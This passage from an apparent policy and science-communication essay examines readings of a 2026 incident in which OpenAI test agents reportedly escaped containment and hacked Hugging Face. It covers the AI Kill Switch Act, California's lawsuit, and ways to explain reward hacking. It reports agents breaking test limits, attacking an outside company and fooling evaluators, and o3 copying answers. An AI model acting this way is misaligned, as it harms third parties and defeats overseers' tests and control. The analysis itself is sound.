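An experiment can separate the effect of a story from that of other news, and at least one large study has done this for warnings about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in 2025 with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about harms it was already causing or about its benefits. They then rated their worry about various risks.

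The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In any case, participants were more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments showed no sign that talk of human extinction distracts the public from problems AI is already causing, as critics had argued it would.

The study shows that a few headlines can change how dangerous AI seems, at least briefly, though it included no jokes or reward hacks. If serious headlines can raise concern, comic ones might lower it, although the health studies suggest that any effect would be small. The study also suggests that people judge different AI risks separately, so worry about one need not reduce worry about another. A joke about reward hacking might then lower concern about that problem without changing fears about jobs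 or killer robots. Researchers who asked only how worried people were about AI in general would probably miss the change.

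## What each reading asks of lawmakers and courts

Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but a lawmaker who agrees still has to decide what went wrong in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, because each of the four readings implies a different remedy.

| Reading | Remedy it suggests | What the remedy can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Quality standards, and patience until models improve | A capable system with a bad target may meet the standard |
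| Optimization | Tests that leave a shortcut open, incident reports, distrust of high scores | Careless security around the test |
| Rebellion | Powers to shut systems down | The training that produced the behavior |
| Human error | Negligence claims and security duties | A model that will look for the next gap |

These remedies overlap. Incident reports are useful on any of the readings, and a sealed test protects outsiders from a clumsy system as well as a skilled one. So a law can fit a reading that did not influence it. Showing that a reading did influence a law would take evidence such as a sponsor's own explanation, or a legal filing that adopts one reading and rejects another.

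### Waiting for better models

If a system failed because it lacked skill, making it more capable should solve the problem. A regulator who accepts the incompetence reading can therefore set a minimum standard of accuracy and otherwise leave developers to improve their products, which they already have commercial reasons to do.

The optimization reading does not support the same conclusion. More skill raises the score but improves the real result only as far as the score and the goal agree. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an example from hiring. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. After several months, Amazon's engineers discovered that the tool gave lower ratings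 to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

A more capable model would have copied Amazon's past hiring more faithfully, including its bias. It would also have done better on an accuracy test that compared its ratings with Amazon's past decisions, so it would have passed a quality standard based on that test despite the bias. On the optimization reading, a regulator has to find out how a system got its score. One way is to run the system with a shortcut available and again with it closed, as Thaman and researchers at Cursor did.

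Some of the most capable models of late 2026 had very low cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, probably in good part because of how developers trained them. Those rates might seem to justify waiting for better models, but a government that waits is relying on developers to keep doing that work without requiring it.

Waiting can be harmful even if the incompetence reading is correct, because the number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls. If the rate halves in a year but use triples, there will be 50 percent more failures at the end of the year than at the start.

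### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make the largest AI companies maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Companies would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

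If the department found that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, such as suspending some users or shutting down the whole system. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

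The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took over in January, when he would become the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

One event that would trigger the bill's power to shut down AI is a "loss-of-control scenario", defined as one in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". This definition is much closer to reward hacking than to rebellion, because a model can meet it without defying anybody. The bill's examples are more like rebellion, and include a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism or gains unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

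Read literally, the definition could also cover a coding agent that fakes its tests while working for a customer. The developer did not intend the agent to pursue passing tests for its own sake, and the bill's examples do not limit the definition to more serious cases. Companies might then have to report a great many minor hacks to the department.

Yet the same definition might not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test. The definition excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). Broadband Breakfast pointed this out and added that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, while one of the models was unreleased.

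A government lawyer could answer that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking its test when they attacked. METR's findings about the agents' motives would support that argument.

The bill's revenue requirement creates another gap, because it limits the bill to companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was newly released in July 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025, so it would not meet the requirement if each model counts as a separate technology. The department could close this gap by treating a company's models as one technology or using its power to revise the definitions every year.

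A shutdown power also works only if somebody notices the problem. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the company could probably have stopped them by switching those computers off. But according to California's attorney general, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Even a prompt shutdown would not have changed what the models had learned in training.

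### Did talk of "rogue" AI produce the bill?

Lieu used the rebellion reading to promote his bill. The Reuters report *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quotes him calling the bill a response to "an advanced AI model that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". DW also introduced the proposal as a reaction to an agent that "went rogue".

But the bill was drafted before the news broke. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. It already contained the shutdown orders, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario and the exclusion for testing. A U.S. Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, also defined a "loss-of-control scenario".

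The intrusion therefore gave the sponsors a vivid argument for a bill they had already drafted. It may also have led them to introduce the bill sooner, though the dates alone don't prove that. The early drafting may explain why the bill fits the intrusion so badly. People drafting it before July 16 had good reason to exempt tests, because developers use them to find dangerous behavior. They also had no prominent example of a test that had harmed another company. The sponsors then introduced the bill as a response to such a test without removing the exemption.

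### Klonick's case against the kill switch

Eight days after OpenAI's admission, Klonick argued on the legal site Lawfare that hype was leading regulators to the wrong remedy. She described three views of the attack. Admirers of AI thought it had happened because OpenAI's models were so good. People who feared human extinction agreed, but thought this was terrible news. A third group, which included many security professionals, thought it had happened because OpenAI was bad at containing its models.

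The admirers and the alarmed disagree about nearly everything else, but both believe the machine is powerful, and that belief helps OpenAI sell its products. Klonick borrowed the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. She objected that OpenAI had described a failure of its own controls in a way that advertised its models, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public, though she did not think the company had staged the attack.

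In her view, a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, but the intrusion exposed a company that disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and put an outsider at risk. Nobody outside the company oversaw the test, OpenAI had no duty to disclose it beforehand, and it was unclear who would be liable for the damage.

She had two further reasons to worry about choosing the wrong remedy. A false sense of urgency could lead lawmakers to adopt a blunt tool that the government already has in another form. In June, the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. Rules are also hard to remove once companies have adapted to them. She gave the example of website cookie notices, which persist although they achieve relatively little.

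Klonick would instead require companies to report incidents, submit their containment and testing to independent audits, and meet security standards for internal tests. She would also make them liable for harm to third parties. A lawmaker can support all of these measures without believing that AI is about to go rogue.

She is right that internal testing is the main gap. The bill's exemption for structured testing strengthens her argument, although she does not mention it. But the bill is closer to her own proposals than she suggests, because it also requires incident reports. The public might learn little from them, since the bill would exempt companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information requests. Her claim about hype explains Lieu's sales pitch better than it explains the bill, which his office had drafted before OpenAI said anything about the attack.

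A more serious objection is that Klonick's remedies do not address the cause of the behavior. She writes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company they often recognized as outside their task.

Both sides of this dispute had already appeared in an Associated Press story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran in July. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that switching off safeguards was a human decision and that blaming the AI spared the company some criticism. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at CSET, was more struck by how much the system had done without direction, including choosing its target. He called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking.

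If Shea-Blymyer is right, securing the test solves only part of the problem. A developer could test a model in a sealed environment and then release it, still prone to breaking rules, to customers whose systems are much easier to get into. Klonick's audits would examine containment and testing practices, but unless the auditors also looked at what the model had tried to do, they could approve the test without noticing that tendency.

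Lawmakers can order a company to isolate its tests, but the cause is harder to regulate, because an order to give a model the right goals is of little use when nobody knows how to guarantee them. They could require developers to measure how often a model cheats when it has the chance, and to report signs that training has rewarded cheating. OpenAI found such signs in a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. A duty to look for these signs and report them promptly might have drawn attention to the problem before the test began.

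A legal limit on cheating rates would be riskier than a duty to report them, because companies could lower the measured rate by training models whose cheating is harder to detect instead of models that cheat less. METR warned about the danger of such training in 2025.

Klonick's proposals are a good response to the human error, but they need an addition to deal with the optimization. The kill switch is a reasonable last resort on either reading, as long as lawmakers do not expect it to prevent the next attack.

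### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped.

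This is much clearer evidence of a reading's influence than the history of the House bill. Bonta names the rebellion reading, rejects it and builds his case on human error. It is not known whether critics such as Klonick persuaded him. His office also had facts that Lieu and Moran lacked in July, because OpenAI and METR published their long reports in August.

Bonta's case needs the optimization reading as well. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of developing models that "cheat on tasks". These allegations matter because OpenAI could foresee the attack only if it had reason to expect such behavior. If its models had seemed merely inept, or had turned against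 it without warning, the company could say that nobody would have predicted an attack, but that defense is much harder to make if it knew they cheated.

Bonta also says that the models "do not behave predictably". This is compatible with his claim that the attack was foreseeable if OpenAI could expect its agents to look for a way around the test without knowing which one they would find. A court would still have to decide whether foreseeing cheating in general is enough, or whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on another company.

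The human-error reading most naturally suggests a claim of negligence, in which someone harmed argues that another party failed to take reasonable care. Bonta instead relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. The Unfair Competition Law lets him challenge OpenAI's promises as well as its security. He alleges that the company misled the public by claiming to run its tests under strict control and constant oversight.

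Hugging Face would be a more obvious plaintiff in a negligence case. Instead, as Klonick notes with some sarcasm, it joined an OpenAI program that gives trusted partners access to the company's models for defense.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged violations. He also wants civil penalties, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

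If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is 2 percent of the maximum fine for a single day's defiance under the House bill. The court might count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement to a customer as a separate violation, and reach a much larger sum. Still, an order to isolate and monitor tests properly would probably affect OpenAI's conduct more than penalties on this scale.

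OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This is a fair point about the models' tendency to cheat, which no developer has eliminated, but a weaker defense of how OpenAI contained and monitored its test. The reply may even help Bonta, because OpenAI should have expected a problem that every major lab had identified.

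The court has not yet ruled on any of this. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Much of the evidence may therefore emerge only as the case proceeds.

Journalists could report the lawsuit without adopting its reading. Boone opens by saying that OpenAI's system hacked another company "on its own". The headline of Johnson's CyberScoop report, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), attributes the spree to the agents, although Bonta's case is that the company was responsible for it.

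### Explaining the problem to policymakers

The CSET brief shows how to explain the optimization reading to officials without suggesting that the machine is stupid or rebellious. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what designers want), the design specification (the objective they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In the boat race, the ideal specification was to finish, the design specification was the score, and the revealed specification was circling in the lagoon.

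They also use examples without any machines. A captive dolphin in Mississippi learned to trade trash to its handler for fish. It hid trash in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to trade each one for a fish. Nobody would call that dolphin incompetent. In another example, leaders who want better-trained staff require everyone to attend a yearly session, and the staff sit through it and ignore most of it.

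Rudner and Toner then tell policymakers not to worry much about the most entertaining cases. Engineers usually notice when a simulated robot exploits a bug, and they can fix it before anyone uses the system. Rudner and Toner want officials to pay more attention to problems that tests do not reveal and that emerge slowly or at large scale. For example, a social media company may reward its software for keeping people on the site, and the software may learn to promote disinformation or extremist material because some users find it engaging.

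The brief ends with two questions for officials to ask about any system. What objective have its designers specified, and what perverse behavior could come from optimizing for it? For OpenAI's test, good answers to the second question would have included getting the hidden text by a forbidden route and fooling whoever checked the work. The questions would probably not have led anyone to predict an attack on Hugging Face, but they would have given OpenAI a reason to watch for agents trying to get around the test.

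Part of the brief is outdated. Rudner and Toner warned that machines would keep following the letter of their instructions but not the spirit. The agents in OpenAI's test violated even the letter, because their instructions had limited them to one flaw in one program. An official who applied the brief's questions only to the written instructions would have missed the more important objective, which was whatever training had rewarded.

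The same questions can also be used to check a law. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so a company that monitors its systems less closely may have less to report. The exemption for structured testing gives companies a reason to describe more of their work as testing. Drafters could reduce both incentives by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and ending the exemption whenever a test affects an outsider.

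The bill's definition of loss of control, which refers to an unintended goal, closely matches the brief, but the match is not evidence that the bill's drafters had read it. In his own account of the attack, Lieu described an elected leader and "kamikaze" agents, focusing on how the agents had organized themselves rather than on what OpenAI had rewarded.

### Audits and resilience

Other lawmakers have proposed closer supervision of developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, deals with transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations in these areas. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stronger protections, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast reports.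 Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

An audit suits the optimization reading if the auditor reads records of the model's work to find out how it passed its safety tests, because those records could show that it cheated. An auditor who only confirms that the model passed is checking quality, as the incompetence reading suggests.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus more on the institutions around AI than on any single failure. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think that people and organizations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They call for institutional reform and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense.

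They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If so, officials who judge AI by automatic tests will mostly see it at its best. Developers can also most easily turn results into rewards on verifiable tasks, where a model may learn to pass the check without doing what the customer wanted. This is a further reason for regulators to distrust high scores, though it is an inference from their argument, not something they propose.

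Resilience works whichever reading is correct. The California broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, before OpenAI had worked out that its models were involved. Hugging Face did not need to know whether the attacker was rebelling, cheating or malfunctioning. It used a Chinese model to defend itself, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf argued afterwards that defenders need access to nearly the best AI tools within hours or even minutes of an attack.

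In his complaint, Bonta objects to relying on this kind of defense, arguing that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could accept that principle and still want hospitals, banks and software companies to prepare for attacks, since a lawsuit comes only after the damage. But if governments pay for better defenses without making developers liable for what their models do, developers will have less reason to fix the training and tests that produced the attacks.

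## How to explain that a capable system can pursue the wrong target

CSET's brief explains reward hacking with a dolphin that hoarded trash and traded it for fish piece by piece. The example works well because the dolphin is obviously clever. Other writers have used kings, students and car makers. Nobody seems to have tested which explanations give people the right idea about reward hacking, so any advice has to draw on research on crime, climate change and vaccines.

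### Choosing an analogy

Krakovna and colleagues use the myth of King Midas, who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold and then finds that his food and drink do too. The myth clearly separates ability from target, because Midas gets exactly what he asked for and stronger magic would not have helped him.

But the magic also doesn't explain how a computer program could do such a thing. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas surveys 55 comparisons for AI and what each one emphasizes to policymakers. Comparing AI to a god or a demon suggests a force people can't understand or control, but OpenAI's researchers could explain the boat's behavior and could have changed its reward. The myth also suggests that the danger comes from taking orders too literally, which doesn't fit agents that break written rules to pass a test.

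Krakovna and colleagues also compare reward hacking to a student who copies homework, which earns the grade (the proxy) without the learning (the intended goal). The comparison closely fits a language model that copies an answer file, but it fits the boat poorly because the student knows what homework is for and chooses to deceive the teacher. It can even encourage the incompetence reading, since people may assume that a student who copies can't do the work. A writer who uses it for o3 should add that o3 solved the task honestly when it could not reach the answers.

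Teaching to the test suggests less malice. If officials judge a school by its exam results, teachers may drill pupils in exam questions, and results can rise without pupils understanding much more. A skilled teacher may be especially good at raising results this way. The teacher is like the training process, which strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and the pupil is like the agent, which may never learn that the exam was a poor measure. The comparison understates how poorly a score can reflect the goal, because drilled pupils usually learn some of the subject, while the boat never finished the race.

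Emissions cheating conveys skill better than any of these comparisons. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. The cars polluted far more on the road. But people at Volkswagen planned that deception, so a listener may conclude that AI developers also plan reward hacks. Usually, the system has defeated the developers' own test. The comparison works better as a warning that a good test result may not hold outside the test.

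Maas argues that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and that choosing one hides the others. In his example from copyright law, people suing the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Critics replied that the programs store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement. A judge who accepted either comparison would be close to deciding the case.

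A writer can reduce this problem by saying where an analogy fails. For example, a writer might compare the boat to a student who copies homework, but add that the boat, unlike the student, did not know there was anything to learn. This advice is plausible, but nobody has tested it on reward hacking.

A second real example may work better than any analogy. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts through a camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The people watching mistook this for success, and their ratings were enough to reinforce the behavior, whether or not the agent had any idea of deceiving them. Telling this story alongside the boat's would show that a reward hack can look like good work as well as like a disaster.

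### Choosing a word

Writers often have room for only one word to describe reward hacking, especially in a headline. No survey seems to have measured what the common words suggest to readers, so this table is based on their ordinary meanings.

| Word | What it suggests about ability | What it suggests about intent | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | The software is defective | None | The programmers |
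| Glitch | The system malfunctioned briefly | None | Nobody in particular |
| Cheating | The system can get round a rule | It knew the rule and broke it | The system |
| Hacking | The system has technical skill | Deliberate, perhaps criminal | The system or whoever directed it |
| Gaming | The system can find a loophole | Calculating | The system and whoever wrote the rules |
| Rogue | The system can act independently | Defiance | The system |

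"Glitch" is the most misleading of these words for the boat, because it suggests a passing fault that restarting the game might fix. "Bug" is a little better, since some hacks do exploit real bugs in a simulator, and the word at least directs attention to the people who built the system. But a programmer who searched the boat's learning algorithm for an error might find none, because the mistake was in the choice of reward.

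"Cheating" suits a model that recognizes a rule and breaks it, as o3 sometimes did, but it wrongly implies that the boat understood it was breaking a rule. "Hacking" is confusing for a different reason. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hacked a company in the ordinary sense while trying to get around a test, so a reader could conclude that every reward hack involves a break-in.

"Gaming" is probably the best general choice because it suggests skill at exploiting a badly written rule. But it implies more calculation than the boat was capable of, and it is confusing in a story about a video game. A short description such as "the boat scored points without racing" avoids both problems.

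The arguments over "rogue" after the Hugging Face intrusion showed how much one word can leave unclear. Ambiguous words can also cause trouble in laws. Maas points out that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may not be what specialists meant. If a law prohibited AI systems from "cheating", a company could argue that its model had not intended to deceive anybody.

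Frightening words do not reliably lead to action. Maas cites research suggesting that vivid descriptions of injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots".

Many of these problems come from describing machines as people. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) mentions work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, who identify eight kinds of language that describe AI as human and advise writers on avoiding them. A writer could replace "the boat decided to ignore the race" with "training strengthened the behavior that scored points".

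Removing all human-like language would be a mistake, because readers need to know that o3 did recognize that one of its plans was not what the user wanted. Impersonal language can also hide who is responsible. The "black box" label made participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment less likely to overuse an AI, but Maas warns that the label can hide the human decisions behind a system and make the technology seem impossible to change. A sentence such as "OpenAI rewarded the agent for points" avoids both problems because it names the company that chose the reward.

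### How much one word can change

The best-known evidence that a single word can change opinions comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which 485 students read a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting it, but the crime figures were identical. When asked to suggest solutions, 74 percent of the beast group favored enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56 percent of the virus group.

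A second experiment changed only the word "beast" or "virus", and the figures were 71 percent for "beast" and 54 percent for "virus". Participants seldom noticed the influence. Only 3 percent in the first experiment named the metaphor as important to their answer, while most pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a later paper by the same researchers, found that the metaphors affected even people who could not remember them.

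The word affected answers only when it described crime. When participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, the two groups gave almost identical answers. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. In another experiment, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose the police or prisons. There was no such difference when it came in the last sentence.

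In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tried to repeat the main result in four experiments that added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and found no effect of metaphor. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they saw. The first three experiments could easily have missed a small effect, but they made the fourth large enough to look for one.

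Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on how researchers classified one possible answer, starting neighborhood watch programs. People had seen this as enforcement in 2011 but saw it as social reform by 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it and combined data from Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment with new data of their own. In the combined data, 34.0 percent of the beast group and 29.6 percent of the virus group chose enforcement. Under the old classification, the virus group chose enforcement more often than the beast group in the same data.

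The new classification is reasonable because it follows what people said the answer meant, but a result that depends on one answer is fragile. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment with only two choices, more police patrols or better education. In the beast group, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent in the virus group (p = 0.039). *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) also found an effect among 115 people, but it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included the quarter who had suggested an even mix of solutions.

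These studies suggest that a metaphor can have a small effect. In the two-choice experiment, responses differed by about 8 percentage points between the metaphors and by about 22 between Republicans and Democrats. If words for AI work in a similar way, replacing "glitch" with "gaming" will not make up for leaving the boat's score out of a story. The better word is still worth choosing, especially in a headline, because it takes no extra effort and may shape how people read the rest.

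Nobody seems to have repeated the crime experiment with words for reward hacking. A researcher who did could also ask participants for their own comparisons. *From tools to thieves* (2025) studies the metaphors people use for AI, on the grounds that people often struggle to put their views of complex systems into words. A participant who compared the boat to a broken toy would probably interpret its behavior differently from one who compared it to a tax lawyer or a mutineer.

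### Explaining the mechanism

Research on climate change suggests that briefly explaining how something works can do more than choosing a better word. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark asked 270 park visitors and community college students in the San Diego area to explain global warming. Only 12 percent mentioned gases trapping heat. None gave the central point, that the Earth takes in visible light and gives off infrared light, and that greenhouse gases absorb the infrared and slow its escape.

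Eighty percent accepted that the world was warming, but 74 percent wrongly named damage to the ozone layer as a major cause. People can be right about a danger but wrong about its cause. Someone who blames ozone damage may support a ban on certain sprays and overlook power stations. Similarly, someone who expects AI to rebel may support a kill switch and overlook what developers reward.

Ranney and Clark found that 2 to 45 minutes of instruction lastingly improved people's understanding and made them more likely to accept climate change, whether they were liberal or conservative. *Improving Americans’ Modest Global Warming Knowledge* (Ranney, Clark and colleagues, 2012) reported large gains from a 400-word text in an experiment with 149 people.

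Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020) also studied explanations of this kind in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*. Perkins says in Washington State University's *Knowledge of greenhouse gas effect shifts public opinion on global warming* that a significant portion of participants changed their attitudes after learning the mechanism.

Explanations do not work on everyone. Teaching people how global warming works has repeatedly increased acceptance that humans cause climate change, but people often dismiss facts that go against their existing attitudes (Taube et al., 2023). Ranney and Velautham (2021), in *Climate change cognition and education*, warn that no single "silver bullet" may ever emerge. Brief information can also do harm, as in one of Ranney and Clark's experiments, where misleading statistics made people less willing to accept climate change and much less confident in what they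 knew.

Reward hacking may be easier to explain than climate change in one respect, because fewer people have a political identity tied to it. It is harder in another, because the boat and o3 arrived at their hacks in different ways. Ranney and Clark managed to fit the mechanism of global warming into 35 words. An explanation of reward hacking of the same length might read:

Developers usually cannot measure exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Training strengthens whatever behavior raises that measure, including tricks that defeat the developers' purpose. A more capable system can find more of these tricks.

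Nobody has tested this wording. It leaves out whether a system knows that a trick is unwanted, because that varies from case to case. It uses "can find" because some of the strongest models in Gray Swan's tests rarely cheated.

Someone who already thinks the boat was inept may also need a direct correction. Science teachers sometimes use refutation texts, which state a misconception, explain that it is wrong and replace it with a better account. Research on science teaching generally favors these texts over ones that give only the correct account, but this finding may not apply to reward hacking.

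Saying only that the boat did not fail to learn would be an incomplete correction, because the reader would still wonder why it went in circles. The next sentence has to explain that it learned to collect points because OpenAI had rewarded them. The new explanation must also be accurate, unlike the comparison of OpenAI's agents to a dog that finds the garden gate open.

### Making the joke depend on the measure

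Nautilus' *A Scientist Walks Into a Bar …* (2024), by a scientist who also performs stand-up comedy, argues for humor in science communication. It cites a review that found a good humorous approach almost always helps and does not make the scientist seem less trustworthy. Jokes also hold attention because people wait for the punch line. In the article, the researcher John Cook says a communicator can bring people in with humor and then give them enough information to understand the threat.

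Nautilus describes an experiment in which people hesitant about the measles vaccine read a passage from *The Daily Show* with or without its jokes. The version with jokes reduced their hesitancy more and made them less angry. In a 2021 study, jokes that exposed a flawed argument countered false beliefs about the HPV vaccine better than plain corrections did, and participants found the jokes more credible.

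Other evidence is less favorable. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) cites research finding that humor makes messages only slightly more persuasive and can make their source less credible. In April 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were new, the study showed 190 Americans an invented Twitter post attributed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some versions joked that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child needn't worry about the vaccine's contents.

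People who found the joke funnier felt less anger and resistance, but the joke also increased resistance regardless of how funny people found it. On a seven-point scale of attitudes toward the vaccine, the first effect was an estimated gain of 0.09 points and the second a loss of 0.16. The net loss of 0.07 is too small to matter much in practice. The researchers suspected that the joke had made the CDC seem flippant.

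The difference may exist partly because the ball pit joke made light of a worry that some of its readers had, while Cook's jokes make fun of bad reasoning. In one of his cartoons, a man in the snow says it is cold, so global warming doesn't exist. Below, the same man stands outdoors at night and says it is dark, so the sun doesn't exist.

Jokes about the boat can also encourage different explanations of its behavior. A joke about a machine that can't steer makes people more likely to think the system is incompetent, while one about foolish programmers makes them more likely to blame human error. A joke about the difference between scoring points and winning the race only works if the audience understands that the boat was rewarded for points.

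Cook's method could work for the boat too. If someone says the boat must be a bad player because it never finished the race, one could reply that a referee must be a terrible footballer because he runs around for 90 minutes without scoring. The referee looks hopeless only to someone who judges him by the wrong aim. The comparison is untested. It is also imperfect, because a referee isn't supposed to score, whereas OpenAI's researchers did want the boat to race.

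Jokes about the climate, vaccines or boats still need facts behind them. Communication researcher Sara Yeo says in Nautilus that decades of research show information alone is not enough to change attitudes and behavior. Ranney and Clark's results suggest this is too pessimistic when the information explains a mechanism people did not know. The two views are compatible if humor gets people to read an explanation they would otherwise have skipped.

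### Rewriting a comic news item

The following invented news item is typical of how a writer might tell the story of the boat for laughs.

> **AI skipper flunks boat race**
>
> Speedboat drivers can relax about robots taking their jobs. An AI playing the video game CoastRunners spent its race circling a lagoon, ramming other boats and catching fire. The glitchy captain never found the finish line, and its makers at OpenAI had better send it back for more lessons.

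Almost every event in it is true, but a reader would come away with the wrong explanation. The rewritten version keeps the comedy.

> **Boat-racing AI outscores humans without finishing the race**
>
> An AI playing the video game CoastRunners never finished its race. It kept circling a lagoon, ramming other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI's researchers wanted the AI to finish the race, but they rewarded it for points, and it could keep scoring in the lagoon because the targets there kept reappearing. More training with the same reward probably wouldn't get it to the finish line, and a more capable AI might just collect more points.

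The new headline puts the surprise first, so the reader knows from the start that there were two ways to win. The crime experiments suggest that wording is most likely to matter at the start.

The revision removes "glitchy" because nothing had malfunctioned. It changes "never found the finish line" to "never finished" because the original wording suggests that the boat was looking for the line. It keeps the fire and the collisions because they are true and funny.

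The score is the most important addition because it shows the AI's skill. The remark about human players is a joke, but it also keeps the 20 percent figure from sounding like proof that the AI was better at handling a boat. A reader who knows only the score might still think the AI had ignored its orders, so the next sentence gives the intended goal and explains that OpenAI's researchers chose the reward.

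The ending corrects the most important error in the original, the idea that more lessons would solve the problem. "Probably" and "might" are necessary because nobody can be sure what further training would have produced. The last four words return to the fire as a punch line, but the joke now depends on the difference between skill and target.

An editor with room for only one extra sentence could add, "OpenAI had rewarded it for scoring points, and it outscored human players." This gives the measure, who chose it and the result, but leaves out what a stronger system would do.

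The rewrite is untested. Researchers could show each version to a different group and ask whether more training with the same reward would get the boat to finish the race. They should also ask which version people would share, because a clearer version will do little good if fewer people read it.

### When stressing skill misleads

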